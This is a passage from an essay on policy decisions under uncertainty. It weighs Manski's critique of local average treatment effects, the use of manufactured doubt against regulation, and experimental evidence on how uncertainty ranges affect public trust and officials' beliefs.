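An exact answer about half the people is thus compatible with a very wide range for the whole population.

Manski uses the term design-based inference for research that looks for comparisons resembling a randomised experiment, such as between students just above and just below the cut-off for a subsidy, even if they cover only some of the people who matter. In 2010 Angrist and Jörn-Steffen Pischke credited such research with a "credibility revolution" in economics. Manski thinks this research sacrifices relevance for certainty. He compares it to the joke about a drunk who looks for his keys under a street lamp because the light is better there, and says that local average treatment effects (LATEs) are not relevant to policy.

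That goes too far. A government deciding whether to send everyone a letter needs to know about the compliers, because they are the only people whose behaviour the letter would change. The range from −19 to 31 doesn't matter here. But a government that wants to make training compulsory also needs to know about the 30% who never enrol, and it would be guessing if it assumed that they too would gain 8 points.

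Imbens answered critics of LATE in a 2010 article called "Better LATE Than Nothing". The title is fair if the alternative is no credible estimate. But a researcher can report both the estimate for compliers and the range for everyone, as *Instrumental Variables* recommends.

### Can honest ranges help people who want delay?

Some people worry that admitting uncertainty makes it easier to put off a necessary policy. In *Merchants of Doubt* (2010), the historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway described how a few scientists, often with links to industry or political think tanks, cast doubt on the dangers of smoking, acid rain and global warming. A 1969 tobacco company memo included the line "Doubt is our product." The dispute over the 2025 climate reports has revived the concern.

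The strategy relies on the idea that governments should wait until scientists are sure. A planner who compares regrets has no reason to accept this, because waiting is also a choice and may be riskier than acting. In the earlier pollution example, adding a theory of severe harm strengthened the case for acting.

Researchers can also work out what would have to be true for a doubter's theory to hold. In the 1950s the statistician Ronald Fisher suggested that a gene might cause people both to smoke and to get lung cancer. Jerome Cornfield and his colleagues replied in 1959 that if smokers have nine times the lung cancer risk of non-smokers, and a gene explains all of the difference, the gene must be at least nine times as common among smokers. If 10% of non-smokers had it, at least 90% of smokers would need to have it, and if 12% of non-smokers had it, the theory would be impossible. Nobody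 knew of a gene remotely like that. Cornfield and his colleagues could therefore show that Fisher's suggestion was a poor reason for delay without claiming certainty.

This kind of reply takes longer to explain than the doubt does, and a lobbyist can always quote only the convenient end of a range. So the worry is reasonable, but mainly as a reason to publish the range together with the consequences of being wrong in each direction.

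In 2004, the policy scholar Daniel Sarewitz argued that environmental disputes are often about values, and that more research can make them worse by giving each side facts that suit it. He wanted people to debate their values openly first. Manski's method also requires a welfare function before anyone can choose a policy, but it includes no way to agree on one.

### Do ranges reduce public trust?

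Officials may also fear that the public will stop trusting them if they admit uncertainty. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports four online experiments that tested this with 4,249 people in total. In the first, 1,122 people read a short text about unemployment, tigers in India or global warming. Some saw only an estimate, such as 1,484,000 unemployed people in Britain. Others also saw a range, "minimum 1,413,000 to maximum 1,555,000", or a sentence warning that the number could be somewhat higher or lower. The table shows average ratings on a seven-point scale.

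| Version of the text | Trust in the number | Trust in the report's writers |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate only | 4.52 | 4.55 |
| Estimate and range | 4.31 | 4.58 |
| Estimate and verbal warning | 3.51 | 4.19 |

Across the four experiments, adding a range slightly reduced trust in the number and made no clear difference to trust in its source. Verbal warnings reduced both kinds of trust more. In the fourth experiment, on migration, people who disliked immigration trusted the figures less, but the range affected them no differently from anyone else.

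The researchers then tested a real article on the BBC News website in October 2019. Among 1,531 readers, those who saw that unemployment was "3.9% (between 3.7% and 4.1%)" considered the figure a little less certain than those who saw no range, but they trusted it and the statisticians about as much. *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues, 2023) reports a similar pattern for COVID-19 statistics in a survey experiment with 10,519 people.

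These results are reassuring about ordinary margins of error, but less so about partial identification. Most of the ranges were narrow and surrounded a best estimate. When the third experiment gave only a range, with unemployment falling "by between 17,000 and 215,000", trust in the number dropped by about half a point, though trust in the civil servants responsible did not clearly change. An identified set usually has no best estimate and may include zero, as the set for the death penalty's effect did. The BBC's range was compatible with a fall from the previous rate of 3.8%, but the article still reported that unemployment had risen. The health review *Uncertainty communication, trust and health promotion* adds that people may respond better to narrow ranges than to wide ones.

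Stating uncertainty can also affect what people intend to do. *Alternative Presentations of Overall and Statistical Uncertainty for Adults’ Understanding* reports randomised trials in Norway and the United States that gave people information about whether wearing glasses protects against COVID-19. Participants who saw a margin of error, or a statement about how certain the evidence was, were less likely to say they would wear glasses during a surge in cases. In Norway, adding the margin of error to a plain-language summary also reduced trust in the information. In the United States, any such effect was smaller and not statistically significant. It is reasonable to be less keen on a measure that may not work, but glasses are cheap and nearly harmless, so wearing them could be sensible even if the benefit is doubtful. A health agency that reports the uncertainty should probably also say when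 a measure is cheap and low-risk.

### How do officials use uncertain evidence?

People who argue that "the client needs a point" assume that policy makers cannot cope with anything else. In *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?*, Vivalt and Coville (2023) studied government officials, aid agency staff and researchers, mainly through the World Bank and the Inter-American Development Bank. Participants estimated how well a development programme would work, saw the results of new studies, and revised their estimates.

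They reacted more to good news than to bad, and paid too little attention to confidence intervals, the ranges that express sampling error. Together, these biases could lead someone to expect an effect almost 10% larger than the evidence justified, with a margin of error 31% too narrow. But the officials were not significantly more biased than the researchers, so ranges seem to be about as difficult for the experts who write the reports as for policy makers.

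Participants responded better when they saw the number of people in a study instead of a confidence interval. *How Research Affects Policy* (Hjort, Moreira and colleagues, 2021) similarly found that Brazilian mayors would pay to learn the results of research and valued larger studies more. However, sample size does not show whether a study has identification problems, and officials seem less consistent in how they weigh those. The mayors did not distinguish between studies from rich and poor countries. American education officials surveyed by Nakajima (2021) preferred studies from places like their own, but had no preference between experiments and observational studies.

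How researchers describe uncertainty can also push people towards all-or-nothing choices. In *Which Type of Statistical Uncertainty Helps Evidence-Based Policymaking?* (2021), members of the Irish public decided whether to introduce a new bus line to reduce traffic jams. Those who learned only whether the evidence was statistically significant treated the evidence much more like a yes-or-no answer than those who saw the probability that the bus line would help.

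The experiment closest to Manski's proposal took place at the 2015 Paris climate conference. Bosetti, Weber and colleagues, in *COP21 climate negotiators’ responses to climate model forecasts*, asked 217 policy makers, more than half of them active negotiators, how likely various amounts of warming were by 2100. Only 18% gave probabilities that added up to 100%, a practical problem for anyone who wants officials to put probabilities on theories.

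The policy makers then saw climate models' forecasts for a particular path of emissions and answered again. About 61% moved towards the forecasts and another 19% adopted them almost exactly, but on average their answers stayed closer to their original beliefs than to the forecasts. A comparison group of 140 business students moved further.

Some policy makers saw only the average forecast and the range containing 90% of the models. Others also saw a dot for every model, and their answers were more likely to end up close to the forecasts. So the more detailed picture of scientific disagreement made the science more persuasive. The exception was warming above 4°C, where the dots gave no advantage, although a cautious planner would worry about that outcome most.
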